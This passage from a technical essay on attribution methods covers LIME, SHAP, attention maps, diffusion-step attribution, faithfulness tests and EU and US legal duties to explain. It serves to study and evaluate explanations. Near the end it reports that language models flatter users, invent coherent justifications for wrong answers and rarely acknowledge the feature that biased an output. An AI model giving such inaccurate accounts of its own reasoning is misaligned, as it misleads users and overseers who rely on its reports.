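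Intervening at a chosen step is more informative. In what Nguyen calls denoising-stage attribution, the analyst disturbs one stage, runs the remaining steps and measures the change in the final output. Nguyen defines the method for language models that use diffusion, but *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar experiment on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that needs only four steps. Suppressing the internal features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

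The same word can therefore have a large score at one step and none at another. In the cube example, removing "red" only after the first steps might leave the layout intact, but could also come too late to change the colour.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) measures how much a denoising step determines the final image by comparing the images that the model could still produce before and after that step. If 40 percent of the possible images had a red cube before the step and 95 percent had one after it, the step largely settled the colour. The paper uses this method to attribute images to training data, but it would also work for attributing them to prompts. The method requires a sampler that adds new noise during generation, because a deterministic sampler can complete an unfinished image in only one way.

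### Attention maps as the usual comparison

The best-known methods for mapping words to pixels work without removing any part of the input. In the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, each position in the unfinished image distributes weights over the words of the prompt. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu, et al., 2022) introduced DAAM, which enlarges these weights to the size of the image and combines them across layers and denoising steps. This produces one heat map per word from a single generation with its own seed.

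Tang and colleagues checked whether the maps for nouns outlined the right objects, and asked people to rate maps for all kinds of words. They found that the maps for descriptive adjectives cover too much of the image. The map for "red" might therefore cover the sphere and the background as well as the cube. This would not establish that "red" changed those regions, because attention weights show where the model used a word, not what the picture would look like without it. Generating the picture again without the word, using the same seed, and comparing the two pictures would test this.

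The maps also depend on how the attention weights are combined. DAAM averages over all attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gets better maps by selecting the heads most relevant to a concept.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, instead derive a map from the model's noise predictions. They use the way these predictions depend on a word to calculate how much information the word provides about each pixel. The picture stays fixed, much as the original answer does with the log-probability scalarizer, so changes in composition cannot affect the result. *DiffusionPID* (2024) extends this approach to information that several words share. Both methods rely on the network being close to an ideal denoiser.

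### Words, tokens and padding

An attribution method can remove a word either from the prompt's text or after the text has been encoded. Before the generator uses a prompt, a text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that can also reflect the tokens around it. Deleting "red" from the text changes the other tokens' numbers, whereas removing only the encoded "red" may leave traces of it in the numbers for "cube".

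*Follow the Flow* (2025) uses the second rule. It encodes the full prompt, keeps some tokens and replaces the others with padding, the filler that brings every prompt to a standard length. In one example, the encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican by itself. Scores for single tokens can therefore look arbitrary even when the score for the whole word makes sense.

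Padding is not always an empty baseline either. *Seg4Diff* (2025) examines diffusion transformers, the architecture of many newer generators, and finds that individual padding tokens attend to distinct regions of the image even when the prompt contains no words. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies a newer editing model that copies a colour or style from a reference picture. Transplanting only the encoded padding tokens from one generation into another transferred the colour or style almost as reliably as transplanting all text tokens, while transplanting only the words of the instruction almost never did.

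These studies of newer models examine internal mechanisms and do not test LIME or SHAP. The surrogate and Shapley-type results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and from older editing models, so they may not apply to the newer ones. If a model stores a colour in its padding tokens, a map that covers only the instruction's words would miss those tokens. Deleting words before the text is encoded lets the padding tokens change too, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the word tokens.

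## What attributions leave hidden in a generative model

An attribution map of a prompt's words looks just as convincing when the image generator has stored the colour in its padding tokens, which the map does not cover. Scores for a language model's prompt have the same weakness, because there are no true scores to compare them with. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by changing the input based on the scores and measuring how the output changes.

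### Four tests of a ranking

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, trace the common tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced deletion and insertion curves in 2018, and to DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020.

- **Deletion:** remove the features one after another, starting with the highest score. The output should fall quickly.
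- **Insertion:** start from an empty input and add the features in the same order. The output should rise quickly.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove all the top features at once. The output should fall a long way.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the top features. The output should stay close to the original.

The film review shows how these tests can disagree. SHAP ranks its words in the order "impress", "never", "fails", while LIME with its default text weights ranks them "never", "fails", "impress". Comprehensiveness and sufficiency here use only the top-ranked word.

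| Test | SHAP's ranking | LIME's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | 3, 1, −2, 0 | 3, −1, 2, 0 |
| Insertion: output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 additions | 0, 2, −1, 3 | 0, −1, 1, 3 |
| Comprehensiveness: fall without the top word | 2 | 4 |
| Sufficiency: fall with only the top word left | 1 | 4 |

LIME's ranking does better on comprehensiveness, because removing "never" lowers the score by four points. SHAP's does better on sufficiency, because keeping only "impress" preserves two of the three points. SHAP's ranking also has the lower average under deletion (0.5 against 1) and the higher average under insertion (1 against 0.75). Neither ranking is wrong, so a better result on one test shows only that a ranking suits the change that test makes.

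### Scores that win by keeping more words

These tests remove whole words, which produces unnatural prompts. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions that use the scores themselves instead of a ranking. Each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes the probability of keeping that token, and zeros replace the numerical representation of every token that drops out. The soft version of sufficiency is

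Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Here D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original prompt and for the thinned one, and D₀ is the distance when every token is erased. A result of 1 means the remaining tokens reproduce the original probabilities exactly.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on this test simply by giving high scores to everything, because more tokens then survive. They measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model:

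| Source of the scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed themselves and which also keeps many words.

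Their correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. It raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average matches a target. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4, and the target is 0.6. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, and keeps the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

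Random numbers came last on corrected sufficiency for both language models tested. They scored 0.427 on one model, where the eight real methods scored 0.459 to 0.505, and 0.365 on the other, where the real methods scored 0.419 to 0.467. On corrected comprehensiveness, however, random numbers beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other, and they scored highest on one set of short film reviews. The real methods generally beat random numbers only when the target was above about half of the tokens. Huang and Chan do not know whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model simply needs more context to do the task.

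This comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, but its result still matters for them, because a published faithfulness score means little without a random baseline that keeps the same amount of text.

### Answers that survive masking

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. The paper is about explanations that language models write for their own answers, but researchers check those explanations with the same masking tests. The tests assume that the answer depends on the input, whereas a language model may disregard the input and answer from what it learned in training. The paper cites models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, and models that answer questions whose prompts lack the necessary information.

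Conversely, a large change in a model's output after masking does not prove that the masked content mattered, because removing just a comma can change the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure sensitivity to such small edits separately. They also want runs to be repeated, because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

A model's answer may stay the same after a word is masked because the model never used that word, in which case an explanation that names it is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this interpretation. But the model may also have used the word when it was present and relied on memorized knowledge when it was masked, as could happen when it completes "Paris, the capital of" with "France". A masking test would then reject a correct explanation, and the output alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. This objection is much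 weaker when the prompt contains facts that the model cannot have learned, such as the contents of a private contract.

### The argument for partial transparency

Memory causes trouble for the scores as well as for the tests. The argument that input attributions make a generative model only partly transparent has three premises:

1. An attribution score measures how a chosen property of the output depends on a part of the input, under a chosen way of removing that part.
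2. Much of a generated answer depends on other things, namely the learned weights, the intermediate reasoning and the computation inside the network.
3. A method can give a score only to something that it removes or varies.

It follows that scores for the input leave out much of what produced the answer, even if they are exact.

The first premise restates the definitions of LIME and SHAP, which use only the values of v. To illustrate the second, suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra", which is not in the prompt. The features are "capital" and "Australia", and the probabilities are made up.

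| Words kept | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| capital | 0.01 |
| Australia | 0.05 |
| both | 0.95 |

"Capital" adds 0.01 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. "Australia" adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.94 if it comes second, so its value is 0.495. These scores correctly show that the answer depends on both words, but the model stores the link between Australia and Canberra in its weights, and no feature represents that link.

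Now suppose another model has learned the common mistake that the capital is Sydney, and gives "Sydney" the same four probabilities. Its scores for "Sydney" are again 0.455 and 0.495. A user who compares the two explanations cannot tell which model is correct. The scores also don't show where in the training data the answer came from, or whether the model recalled the city directly or worked it out in several steps.

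Classifiers also depend on learned weights. The film-review model, for example, must have learned what "never fails" means. But the judgement is already in the review, and the model only has to recognise it, whereas a model that answers a question about Australia has to supply the content itself. This difference is one of degree. A generative model that summarises a document takes most of its content from the input, so attributions explain more about a summary than about an answer from memory.

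If the model writes out its reasoning, the steps become part of the generated prefix, and an analyst who can read them can treat them as features. CAGE passes influence through the steps in this way. This approach still can't cover computation that never appears as text.

Finally, the third premise also allows attribution to things other than inputs. SurrogateSHAP already divides credit among contributors to the training data. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built for interpretability, traces an output to input tokens, to concepts in its internal representations and to training data. Such scores cover some of what input scores omit, but they require access to the training data or the model's internals. The conclusion therefore holds for input scores, the only kind most users of a commercial model can calculate.

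### When dependence on the input is the question

Partial transparency is enough when someone wants to know only what the answer depended on. For example, a reader can use scores like ContextCite's to find which passage of a document led to a statement, without knowing how the network processed that passage.

Christoph Molnar defends attribution on such practical grounds in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the newsletter Mindful Modeler. He argues that a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, so perturbation methods apply to it directly. Given "Is this the Krusty Krab?", his example model assigns "No" a probability of about 36 percent, and Shapley values can divide the log-probability of "No" among the eight input tokens. Repeating this for each token of a six-token answer gives a table of 48 scores. The analyst can also group tokens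 into names or paragraphs. Replacing a place name with other place names, instead of deleting it, keeps the sentence plausible but changes what the score means.

Molnar contrasts this with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation inside a network, which he thinks has not delivered, especially for users. He acknowledges that explaining one token by attribution takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and that the scores become much rougher without log-probabilities. His post shows that attribution is feasible for language models, but does not test how faithful the scores are.

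*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureSHAP for programmers who use language models. For code generation, another language model splits the prompt into requirements. For code summaries, a parser splits the code into the method's declaration and its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP removes some of these features, runs the model again and measures how similar the new output is to the original. If a requirement scores near zero, either the model ignored it or the output would have been the same without it, and in both cases the programmer has good reason to check the code.

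To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. The inserted text should therefore score zero. The table gives the range of the inserted text's average score across four models and two tasks. In the harder version of the test, the text came from another prompt in the same collection, so it looked like a real requirement or piece of code.

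| Source of the scores | Nonsense sentence | Text from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.049 | 0.009–0.035 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.041–0.102 | 0.049–0.123 |
| Language model asked to assign scores | not tested | 0.014–0.031 |
| Random numbers | 0.161–0.194 | 0.146–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP clearly beats TokenSHAP, on which it builds, but the test is easy. To save computation, Vitale and colleagues used only the essential combinations of features, which in TokenSHAP are the prompts with a single feature missing. They selected only cases in which removing the inserted text leaves the output unchanged, so a method based on single removals should almost automatically give that text a low score. The test does not show whether the scores of the real requirements are right.

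Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people, including 18 doctoral students and 7 people working in industry, to judge six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The participants rated faithfulness by saying whether the highlighted parts were the most important to the output, but they didn't test the model, so this rating measures plausibility. The evidence for usefulness is more direct, because participants said whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject the output.

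**Checking whether a model uses the picture.** A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in text. Shown a banana that is visibly not yellow and asked for its colour, such a model may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure this habit with Shapley values. Their features are the tokens of the question and patches of the image, and their value function is

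v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

Here p_text is the set of answer probabilities when the model sees only the text, p_S is the set when it sees only the features in S, and p_∅ is the set when it sees none of them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A positive score means that a feature pulls the answer towards what the model would say without looking. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the average text score and the average image score into one number:

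LPB = φ̄_text − [ln(1 + e^(−φ̄_image)) − ln 2]

If the average image score is zero, the bracket is zero and LPB equals the average text score. If the image moves the answer far from the text-only answer, the bracket grows and LPB falls.

They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense and sorted the 7,578 predictions by LPB. Accuracy was 96 percent in the lowest tenth and 15 percent in the highest. LPB separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.835, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two collections of ordinary photographs, the AUROC for one of the models was only 0.631 and 0.640.

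The high figure partly reflects the choice of pictures, because an answer that stays close to common sense is usually wrong when the picture contradicts it. Because of the efficiency property, the scores also add up to a total that an analyst can compute from three runs (with the full input, with the text alone and with no features), so some of LPB's predictive power may not require Shapley values. A high LPB is not always a fault. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give the example of asking which colour people associate with stop signs, which a model should answer from memory.

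Fine-tuning with LPB as a penalty raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, with gains in seven of eight models. In another experiment, a search for prompt prefixes with a low LPB corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers, while a fixed neutral prefix corrected 7. The search covered only true-or-false questions that the model had got wrong, so any change of answer was a correction. The experiment therefore did not measure how many right answers the prefixes would make wrong.

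These experiments needed many attributions, so Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues sped up the computation with a trained explainer like FastSHAP. The explainer takes 0.13 seconds per case, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks takes about 23. The LPB values from the two methods had correlations of about 0.99.

This is the best recent case for using Shapley values on generative models, because the question is how the output depends on the input, and the answer changes what developers can do. It also fits the argument that the scores make a model only partly transparent, since they can indicate that "yellow" came from memory, but not which memory or why the model relied on it over the picture.

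### Looking inside, and asking the model

Internal analysis can examine what input scores omit. For the question about Australia, an analyst could look for a pattern of activity that represents the country, suppress it and see whether the answer changes. Madsen and colleagues describe the limitations of these tools. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activity, can show that the information is there but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large set, but a pattern may help to reconstruct the activity without causing anything the model does.

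Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers should build the explanation into the model. Steerling-8B does this with a library of over 33,000 concepts, and each token's logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. In experiments, the concepts accounted for a greater share of the prediction in larger models, though this evidence comes from the company that makes Steerling-8B. The exact sum also describes only the last stage of the computation, so it does not show how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts.

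Internal analysis is also too complex for people without advanced expertise to use, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues analysed recent conference papers and surveyed practitioners. They argue that explanations of every kind, from feature attributions to sparse autoencoders, rarely influence real work.

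The simplest alternative is to ask the model why it gave its answer. A self-explanation can mention facts that are not in the prompt, which an input score cannot, and anyone can read it. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, for three reasons:

- The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it produced the answer.
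- Asking for an explanation can change the answer.
- Models tend to flatter users and to invent coherent justifications, even for wrong answers.

They see more promise in treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. For instance, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. It could also put the output of another explanation method into plain words, but it may add causal claims that the scores do not support.

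Input attribution can sometimes reveal an influence that a model's explanation of its own output omits. *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu, gives figures from controlled experiments in which only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had caused the bias. If that feature is in the prompt, an analyst can remove it and see whether the answer changes, regardless of the reasons the model gave.

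### Legal duties to explain

Guo and colleagues use that figure in a larger argument about finance. They examine six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and conclude that current methods cannot meet the explanation requirements for systems based on language models. The number of model runs needed for exact SHAP doubles with every token, LIME's rankings vary between runs, and the reasoning a model writes out does not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. They report that 72 percent of UK financial firms use AI, and that the US requirement for lenders to explain refusals covers over $5 trillion of consumer credit. They call for fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on deployment.

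The technical objections to LIME and SHAP can be partly answered. Analysts don't need exact SHAP values for single tokens, because they can use sentences as features, estimate their scores and report the error. Taking more samples also makes LIME's scores more stable. The harder problem is legal, because even a precise score may not be the reason that the law requires.

Guo and colleagues consider six counterarguments, two of which concern hybrid architectures and outcome-based regulation. In a hybrid system, a language model might extract figures from an applicant's documents and pass them to a simple scoring formula that makes the decision. The reasons would come from the formula, and staff could check the extracted figures against the documents. Under outcome-based regulation, regulators would judge lenders by results such as error rates and discrimination. That could protect applicants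 as a group, but a particular applicant would not learn from it why the lender refused.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision.

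When people can begin to rely on this right is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postpones the rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Provisions that were not yet in force and were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a court may have to decide whether the right has any practical effect before December 2027.

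In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit or take other adverse action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the main ones, according to the law firm WBK's summary, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders using opaque models that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act.

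Neither Article 86 nor Regulation B's demand for specific reasons prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method. With a conventional credit model, a lender can list the features that lowered the result most as the principal reasons, provided that it chooses the baseline carefully and does not present the scores as advice on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that such advice cannot, in general, be inferred from the scores. A language model that takes the whole application as text is harder to explain. If the sentence naming the applicant's employer has the most negative score, the lender can truthfully report that this sentence counted most against the application. But the applicant also needs to know what the model had learned about that employer and whether it was true, which the score does not show.
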